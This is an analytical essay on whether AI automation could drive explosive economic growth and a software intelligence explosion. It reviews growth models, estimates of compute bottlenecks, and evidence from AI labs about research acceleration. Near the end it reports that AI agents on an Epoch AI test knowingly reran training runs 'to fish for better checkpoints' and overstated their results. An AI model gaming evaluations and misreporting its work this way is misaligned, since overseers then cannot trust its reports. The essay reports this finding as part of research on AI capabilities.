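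Whether growth explodes in the baseline depends on how strongly new ideas feed back into further growth. Jones and Tonetti call this strength Φ and relate it to the data by an approximate formula:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

The 0.5% is again people's own improvement, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, assumed to be 1% a year. The full model gives Φ = 2.06 for the fast simulation and Φ = 0.95 for the slow one. In the slow simulation, income per person grows at 19% a year after a very long time.

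This puts the slow simulation almost exactly on the boundary. In the approximate formula, growth explodes once x exceeds 1.75%, and the measured value is 1.7%. If x were half the measured value, growth would settle at about 1.3%, below today's rate. We can't distinguish between these outcomes using estimates made by asking ChatGPT about the 1950s. The difference matters less for the next few decades, because growth changes very slowly when Φ is anywhere near 1.

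### Models with faster growth

The forecasts of slow acceleration come from the numbers in the model as much as from its weak links. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues start from Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to use their AI models to develop the next ones. They argue that if the resulting intelligence spread through the economy, it could greatly speed up both technological progress outside AI and the production of goods.

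Their formal model is a network of research sectors, in which progress in one sector can help research in others. Suppose, for illustration, that each 1% advance in chips leads to a further 0.6% advance in chips and 0.5% in AI software, and that each 1% advance in software leads to a further 0.6% in software and 0.5% in chips. In either field alone, the advances would shrink from 1% to 0.6%, then to 0.36%, and so on. If both advance by 1% together, each then gains 1.1%, then 1.21%, and the advances keep growing. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, contrast this network with Jones and Tonetti's model and note that the network allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough.

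The two models treat ideas differently. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas, made from the same goods as everything else, so AI research cannot advance rapidly while hospitals and building sites stay unchanged. Davidson and his colleagues allow some sectors to advance faster than others. In both models, weak links slow an explosion but don't rule it out, as the fast simulation shows. The models differ in the speed of automation and the strength of the feedback, both of which can be measured.

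Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute. He concludes that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, and that output then grows in line with compute while labour's share of income falls towards zero. If compute grew by 20% a year, output would eventually grow by 20% a year too, twice the rate in Bara's example, where people still do some essential physical work. Output growth would become explosive only if compute growth did.

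Jones and Tonetti leave open whether machines will ever do the last few tasks, and simulate both possibilities. Restrepo assumes that they will, so his results describe the long-run outcome but not when it will arrive. Plentiful compute would not be enough to reach that outcome, because physical work also requires robots or other machines for the compute to control.

### The case against extrapolating

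In another post, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey accepts the weak-link model as a way to measure past automation but doubts it as a forecast. He observes that almost nothing in the model is specific to AI and that an economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago.

One of his complaints is that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever task is holding them back. He is right about companies, but they had the same reasons in 1950, so the measured 1.7% already includes the results of such research. His objection holds only if AI makes this research more successful than before.

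Coey makes a claim of that sort about research itself. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and help them choose better experiments, which would raise λ. If φ rose from −2 to −1, Φ in the slow simulation would go from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. But with growth starting at 2%, the explosion would take nearly 120 years to arrive, according to Jones and Tonetti's rough formula of 1/((Φ − 1)·g), where g is the initial growth rate. So Coey could be right about φ even if the next few decades don't look very different.

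He also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input, with their own investment and growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people within any task, so a digital worker is in effect a machine that becomes good at many tasks at once. The model would represent digital workers through a much higher x.

His last proposal may matter most for tasks that machines never fully take over. In the model, machines can replace people at a task but can't help them do it, so a better computer never makes an electrician better at wiring. In practice, people often use AI as a tool. If such tools raised people's productivity at the remaining tasks by 2% a year instead of 0.5%, even an economy with permanent weak links would keep growing at 2%.

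Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they had learned from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could not yet show the effect. In his view, robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and this expectation probably explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones. He thinks that with his assumptions, Jones's model would produce growth close to his forecast.

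That makes the dispute unusually clear, because it depends on when capable robots arrive. McCluskey's evidence on this point is thin. He cites the steady rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the evaluation group METR, and claims that the pattern extends to physical work. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the two robotics papers he mentions show promising dexterity, not machines that could replace an electrician. He regards the remaining work as ordinary hardware engineering, which can still take a long time.

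McCluskey also says σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, but this goes too far. He expects weak links to remain after 2030, mostly in things like energy, and σ would determine how much an energy shortage held back everything else. The value of σ would stop mattering only if firms could expand every essential input as fast as they liked.

The best evidence for Jones and Tonetti's view is the history of earlier inventions. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Computers became far more powerful than almost anyone in 1970 could have expected, yet growth did not speed up. Charles Jones adds that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the Pentagon research agency's 2005 race for them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop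 training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans.

None of these earlier machines could learn new jobs in general, so we cannot tell from history whether AI will follow the same path. The automation rate since 2023 would be better evidence. ChatGPT estimates that the rate has risen substantially in the software industry. If the rate for the whole economy moved from 1.7% towards 4%, the fast simulation would become the better guide. Jones and Tonetti expect a mix of the two simulations. A lasting rise in computers' share of income would be another sign, because in the model that share falls when machines only get better at tasks they already do and rises when they take over more tasks. Nvidia's rapidly growing sales may be an early sign, but they measure what companies spend on chips during a boom, not what the chips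 earn.

### What counts as a task done by people

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. In the essay behind his talk, Jones adds deciding which hypothesis to test. People would keep these tasks for different reasons. Rewiring takes dexterity in cramped spaces, a business deal depends on trust, and spectators want to watch human athletes. In the model, the tasks differ only in how well machines do them compared with people.

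When compute is plentiful, the reasons machines don't do some tasks matter more. In a drug trial, nurses give the doses, patients take months to respond, statisticians check the results and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. In the model, whatever part of this machines don't do counts as labour, and more labour always increases a task's output proportionally. Growth continues as automation spreads because people whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks and increase output there.

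Extra nurses can treat more patients, and extra statisticians can check more results, but the patients, like the cells in the biology laboratory, respond no faster. A regulator's approval is a different kind of limit, because the law may require an official to sign even if a machine could reach the same decision in a second. A company may also insist that a person check results even when a machine's check would be cheaper and just as good. Related models add some of what is missing. For example, data drives automation in a model by Farboodi, Koh and Xia. But the value of 0.3 for σ comes from studies of how firms replace labour with capital, which did not measure how easily a laboratory can replace waiting with thinking.

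## Can AI research ever have enough compute?

A hospital can't replace the patients in a drug trial with chips. An AI company is in a very different position, because most of its experiments already run on chips and more and more of its researchers do too. AI research is therefore the hardest case for the assumption that compute could become plentiful. The argument that it never will goes like this:

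1. Compute buys experiments.
2. Compute also buys AI researchers.
3. More experiments and more researchers always make AI progress faster.
4. So more compute is always worth having.

### Experiments and researchers on the same chips

AI companies use most of their research compute to try things out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that never directly reached a public product. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

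Buying more chips does not always let a company run more experiments. If it buys ten times as many chips but also trains models ten times as large, it cannot test new methods at full size any more often than before.

Compute could also supply a great many AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million, to within a factor of ten. The chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in a day, and models used about 500,000 tokens per attempt on one set of AI research tasks, with attempts lasting up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top human researcher would need no more compute than today's models, and it leaves no chips for serving customers. But even a hundredth of that number, 200,000, would far exceed the thousands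 that leading AI companies employ.

These AI researchers compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share was at most 1% at the start. A sensible company moves chips between the two uses until an extra chip is worth the same in both. Economists have barely begun to model this choice, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it to future research.

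The first two premises are well supported. Whether the gains will continue is much harder to establish, and most research on that question assumes the opposite case, in which a company has a fixed number of chips but unlimited cognitive labor.

### A formula for AI research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with this equation:

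dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, meaning how much the company gets out of each unit of compute. K is research compute, L is cognitive labour (human or AI), and θ is a constant. The equation has the same form as Jones and Tonetti's equation for ideas. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the pace, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work.

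F is the constant-elasticity function again, and σ now measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. For example, a researcher replaces compute with thought by designing one very informative trial instead of running ten careless ones.

Once AI can do all the research, L includes every copy the company can run, and better algorithms allow it to run more copies. Those copies then improve the algorithms further. If this loop makes progress accelerate with little or no growth in hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu work out when that happens with compute held fixed, writing γ for the weight of compute in research:

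| How easily thinking replaces experiments | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments caps F however many AI researchers there are. An explosion is then possible only if φ is above 1, but in that case a constant team of human researchers could have produced one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Whether an explosion is plausible therefore depends largely on σ.

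### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing fell sharply relative to wages over that time, so if compute and thinking replace each other easily, the companies should have used far more compute per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of 2.58 implies that a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

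The second version of the model counts near-frontier experiments, which are trials on the scale of a company's largest training runs:

number of experiments = x · research compute / training compute

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller trials. If a trial a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. Training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of this kind became more expensive relative to wages, even as each calculation got cheaper. Yet companies did not shift from experiments towards people, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

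I would not put much weight on either number.

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. One report put OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute at 1:3 in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the regression tests only whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to chip prices. They didn't, but fast-growing companies with plenty of investors' money have other reasons to hire.

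The first estimate has problems too. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line. Both also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their findings inconclusive.

### A ceiling of about 30

With so little direct evidence, sceptics have borrowed values of σ from other industries. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Tom Davidson works out what such values would mean for AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He gives compute and thinking equal weight and states his results in terms of ρ, the exponent in the constant-elasticity function. At ρ = −0.2, unlimited numbers of AI researchers, however clever, could make software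 progress only about 30 times faster than today. His formula gives these speedups with compute held fixed:

| Increase in AI labour | ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value within this range matters little until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but it already changes the speedup by a factor of three at 1,000-fold growth.

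He has several reasons for expecting AI research to be less constrained than manufacturing. Economists usually estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, so applying the result to a 100,000-fold change is a huge extrapolation. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, rather than making them smarter or faster. Eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

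Davidson also suggests that fast-thinking AI could take only days or weeks to reorganise research around whatever is plentiful, so that the higher long-run value of σ would apply almost at once. The reorganisation may take longer than that. For example, before a company can rely on small trials, it has to run large ones to find out which small trials predict their results. In a toy example, Davidson imagines so many AI researchers that they could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no experiments. He doesn't think this is feasible, and it would not save compute, since the AI researchers also run on chips.

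Davidson's best argument is that there are many ways to improve AI and only one has to work. Researchers might learn from small trials, design better ones, generate new training data or build better tools around an existing model. Experiments are a bottleneck in the constant-elasticity function, but a company can choose the methods that need the fewest experiments. Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines this as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) within a year and without more hardware.

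### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies that each have total compute equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies now | Level of the world's 100 best |
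| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match everything achieved by SlowCorp, which has fewer and slower researchers. If that difference slows progress so much, he argues, having more and faster researchers should speed it up by about as much. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times faster than NormalCorp. Running AutomatedCorp's researchers would take about a fifth of its compute.

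Adding compute may not help AI research as much as losing it would hurt. Greenblatt compares this to a wheat farm, where losing nearly all the water ruins the harvest but having 100 times more hardly improves it. He doubts that AI research works this way, because the compute it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either compute or labour becoming a hard limit.

The commenter with the strongest reply to *Slow corporations* argues that the number of near-frontier experiments is what matters, and that this number did not grow with compute. The commenter asks whether researchers could have developed reasoning models through any number of trials on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Perhaps models that small couldn't learn to reason, in which case the trials would have shown nothing.

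Greenblatt answers that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. Making up for a thousand times less training compute would take a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the normal speed, or about three months at 20 times that speed. But this relies on the disputed speedup, and it works only if the smaller model is large enough to show which ideas are good.

Another commenter objected that SlowCorp seems so helpless partly because researchers developed today's methods for today's mix of staff and chips. A company that had always worked with 625,000 chips per researcher would have automated much more of its experimentation. SlowCorp would then do better than Greenblatt supposes, and the comparison would support a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp.

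### Whether the loop accelerates

A large initial speedup can still fade as improvements get harder to find. The returns parameter r measures how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, r = λ/(1 − φ). If AI does all the research and compute isn't a constraint, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each doubling of software takes less time than the one before, and slows when r is below 1, because each doubling takes longer.

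Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. These estimates are very uncertain, and one has a 90% range of 0.4 to 2.7. If r equals the average of the central estimates, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

These estimates leave out the limit on compute. With chips fixed and σ equal to 1, only the labour part of research effort can grow, so the condition becomes r·(1 − γ) > 1. For a company that minimises its costs, the weight γ equals compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a γ of about two-thirds. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then shrink to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is below 1, so there is no explosion.

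AI researchers seem to think compute matters less than that. In interviews cited in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%. Depending on λ, this implies a γ of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The original r would then have to exceed about 1.3 to 1.6, in the middle of the estimates.

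Forethought's own median estimate for r is 1.2, after a series of adjustments. The adjustment for experimental compute no longer growing lowers r only from 4 to 3, although the model gives compute and thinking equal weight. The paper justifies this small reduction partly by saying that the most important experiments are near-frontier ones, whose number was not growing anyway. Yet Davidson, one of its authors, had argued in his earlier note that research might not need such experiments.

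Experiment size matters so much because better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If small trials are enough, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many trials on the same chips, so research effort doubles and r doesn't need to be reduced. But if trials have to grow along with the largest training runs, better algorithms don't increase how many a company can run, because they make trials and training runs more efficient by the same proportion.

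Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some past progress therefore depended on growing compute, and estimates of r based on that period are probably too high for a company whose compute has stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. As of September 2026, their rough calculation put the feedback from AI to AI research below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though it was rising.

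### What compute can't buy

All these limits come from holding compute fixed. If a company doubles its chips instead, it can double both its experiments and its AI researchers. Even a σ close to zero would not hold back progress then, because both inputs grow together. With Forethought's value of 0.6 for λ, each doubling of compute would make progress about 50% faster, however many chips the company already had, which is the strongest argument that AI research can never have enough compute.

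Compute can be enough for AI research only if it can supply everything that research needs. Chan and colleagues point out that equations that assume this give infinite progress for infinite labour, which is impossible because people or machines must solve some problems in sequence. A large training run can take three months or more. A model meant to help biologists may need measurements that nobody has made. Thousands of agents changing the same system have to agree on which changes to keep, and a company may want a person to approve the result before training begins.

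If steps that more compute can't speed up, such as waiting for a measurement or an approval, take a tenth of a research project's time today, Amdahl's law limits the project to ten times its present speed, however much compute the company buys. Close to that limit, the project has plenty of compute, and the company would gain more from shortening those waits than from buying more chips.

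## What the records of AI laboratories show

Amdahl's law shows how much a slow step could hold back AI research, but not which step is slow today. The most direct evidence on that comes from inside the AI companies, which decide how much of it to share.

### What researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, held in March 2024, before AI agents did much research. The interviewers asked them to imagine a fully automated company in which 30 digital copies replace each employee. Each copy has the same skills as the employee but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments keeps growing at its recent rate, and there is enough extra compute to run the copies.

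The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. They thought the copies could get more out of the same chips by avoiding subtle mistakes and stopping unpromising runs early. Small trials would gain the most, because writing the code for them usually takes longer than running them. But one researcher warned that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-2, even though it works on the larger GPT-3.

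In Davidson's formula, 900 times the labour makes progress twice as fast if σ is 0.5 and 20 times as fast if σ is about 0.93. The interviews with the five researchers therefore left σ, the central parameter, almost as uncertain as before. The sample was also small and came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought considers it most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

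### More code and more experiments

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. But lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

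In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research by METR found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

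Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what a true fourfold gain would mean. On one reading, AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considers such a gain very unlikely. People can write far more code without their overall productivity rising nearly that much. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would become only about 1.8 times faster.

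A randomised experiment avoids the problem of self-assessment. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal. It also compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

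In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday, up from less than one before June, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. An hour of agent time may produce much less than an hour of a researcher's time, or nothing.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This is closer to a measure of research, but OpenAI notes that its compute grew significantly over the same period. The added compute could explain the record even if agents contributed nothing.

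Agents seem to have eased one old bottleneck at OpenAI, which is getting help when research infrastructure breaks. Researchers post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

Anthropic reports two new bottlenecks. People can't review code as fast as Claude helps produce it, and employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. The second bottleneck is harder to interpret, because a company might leave an idea untried for lack of chips, staff or confidence in it. Anthropic gives no waiting times for either, so it is hard to tell how much faster its models would improve without these bottlenecks.

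### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic says people still have an advantage in research judgment, the ability to choose which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to trust. Even when agents designed every trial in an automated safety experiment, people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

To test this ability, Anthropic took sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the AI's step or the human's was better.

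At moments Anthropic picked because the human could have done better, Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model of November 2025. At a separate set of 127 moments when the human had already chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

With these two win rates, a model would beat the researchers at more than half of all decisions only if they chose badly more than two-thirds of the time, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff. A researcher could still gain by taking Claude's suggestion when it was better, but recognising those cases also takes judgment.

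The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments. It suggests that this kind of judgment is improving quickly. But the test covers only next steps within an investigation, and deciding which investigation to start may be a different skill. A Claude model also judged the suggestions and may have favoured those that resembled its own.

OpenAI's figures suggest that people still provide most of the direction for its agents' work. Very little of the text the agents produce is high-level planning. This is weak evidence by itself, because a decision takes fewer words than a program, so agents could make many decisions without the share growing much. OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figure doesn't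 distinguish small corrections from interventions that saved the task.

OpenAI published newer results on 18 November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a trained model. Such coding usually has a clear goal, so a lack of research judgment can't be the agents' only limitation.

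Interventions matter more as the number of agents grows. In an eight-hour day, one scientist can supervise about eight projects if each needs an hour of attention, or 48 if each needs ten minutes, however many agents the company can run. *SciΠvot* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of scientific judgment, concludes that running many projects at once depends on giving agents better judgment. Adding rules and automatic checks can help, but models follow instructions less reliably as the list grows.

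Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it never learned good judgment. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Anthropic estimates that setting the direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If people could never do that part faster, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 11 times if it is 9% of the work and 100 times if it is 1%. So judgment could limit research and still allow far more acceleration than anyone has yet measured.

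### How much faster AI is improving

More code and experiments don't necessarily produce better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore looks at how fast the models themselves are improving. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

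The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

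Unreleased models are important to this result. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in speed. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

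Anthropic's public statements have been a poor substitute for its internal records. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic also said there that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

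Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz writes in a summary that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

This finding covers only one company for one year, and progress can keep accelerating even while a constraint slows it. If slow code review held Anthropic to twice its old speed when it could have reached three times, review would be a binding constraint, and METR could still be right that nothing prevents further acceleration. The finding is evidence against a ceiling close to today's speed, but it is much less informative about which input Anthropic would most want more of.

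### From twice as fast to superintelligence

If AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than that, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. To double the total rate, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses 2 to 3, because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain.
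2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. She gives the two equal weight and sets σ to 1, so a given speedup in algorithms requires the square of that speedup in labour. This gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speedup has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. She guesses that it is now about 10.

The first step makes sense if algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. If they supplied half, for instance, their contribution would have to rise from one of two units of progress a year to three of four.

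Cotra notes that her result matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a roughly 12-fold speedup with internal models. These reports offer some support, but they share the weaknesses of the fourfold figure from March. Her estimate is also very sensitive to METR's. If the overall speedup is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of the extra progress, the second step requires labour to speed up only 2 to 3 times. If the overall speedup is 3, it requires labour to speed up about 12 to 18 times.

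The choice of σ matters less here than it does for distant forecasts. With σ at 5/6, improving algorithms three times as fast would take 12 times the labour instead of 9. But with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour could not more than double the rate of improvement. If AI labour has already more than doubled that rate, the lowest estimates of σ borrowed from other industries are too low for AI research, at least at Anthropic's current level of compute.

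Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the researchers who make the next AI. What she calls the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which is a much stronger claim than a tenfold speedup today. Under her assumptions, progress with a fixed number of chips would accelerate by itself only if the returns parameter r were above 2, which is higher than the central estimates. Anthropic would therefore need either unusually high returns to research or a growing supply of chips to keep accelerating. A growing supply is likely for now, but compute would then explain part of the acceleration.

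### Agents working alone

Agents have so far done badly at whole research projects, which one might not expect if they already made researchers many times as productive.

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could match an innovation that people had made but that the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, called InnovationEval. The innovation was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and were asked to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

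Fable 5's method produced no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, apparently by copying earlier methods. It also made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared results after similar running times, the figure fell to 15%.

Both agents also overstated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look good, and their reasoning records show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. A person therefore has to check everything such an agent reports.

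Newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still fell short of its results. Their difficulty was at least partly in carrying out an existing idea, so a shortage of new ideas doesn't fully explain the failure.

However, InnovationEval is a hard test, and so far it covers only one innovation. Epoch AI chose a method that had already worked, whereas many human projects fail. Comparing the agents with people would require knowing how often a good researcher, given the same 3,000 hours and no knowledge of SDPO, would find something as useful.

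A second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoids this problem by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents worked for six days with thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders already knew one good answer, which may have made them less open to others.

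*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test of whether compute holds agents back. Its system, ResearchArena, let three agents choose a research idea, run experiments and write a paper with very little guidance. The agents wrote 117 papers on 13 computer science topics for about $9 each, and none was good enough for a leading conference.

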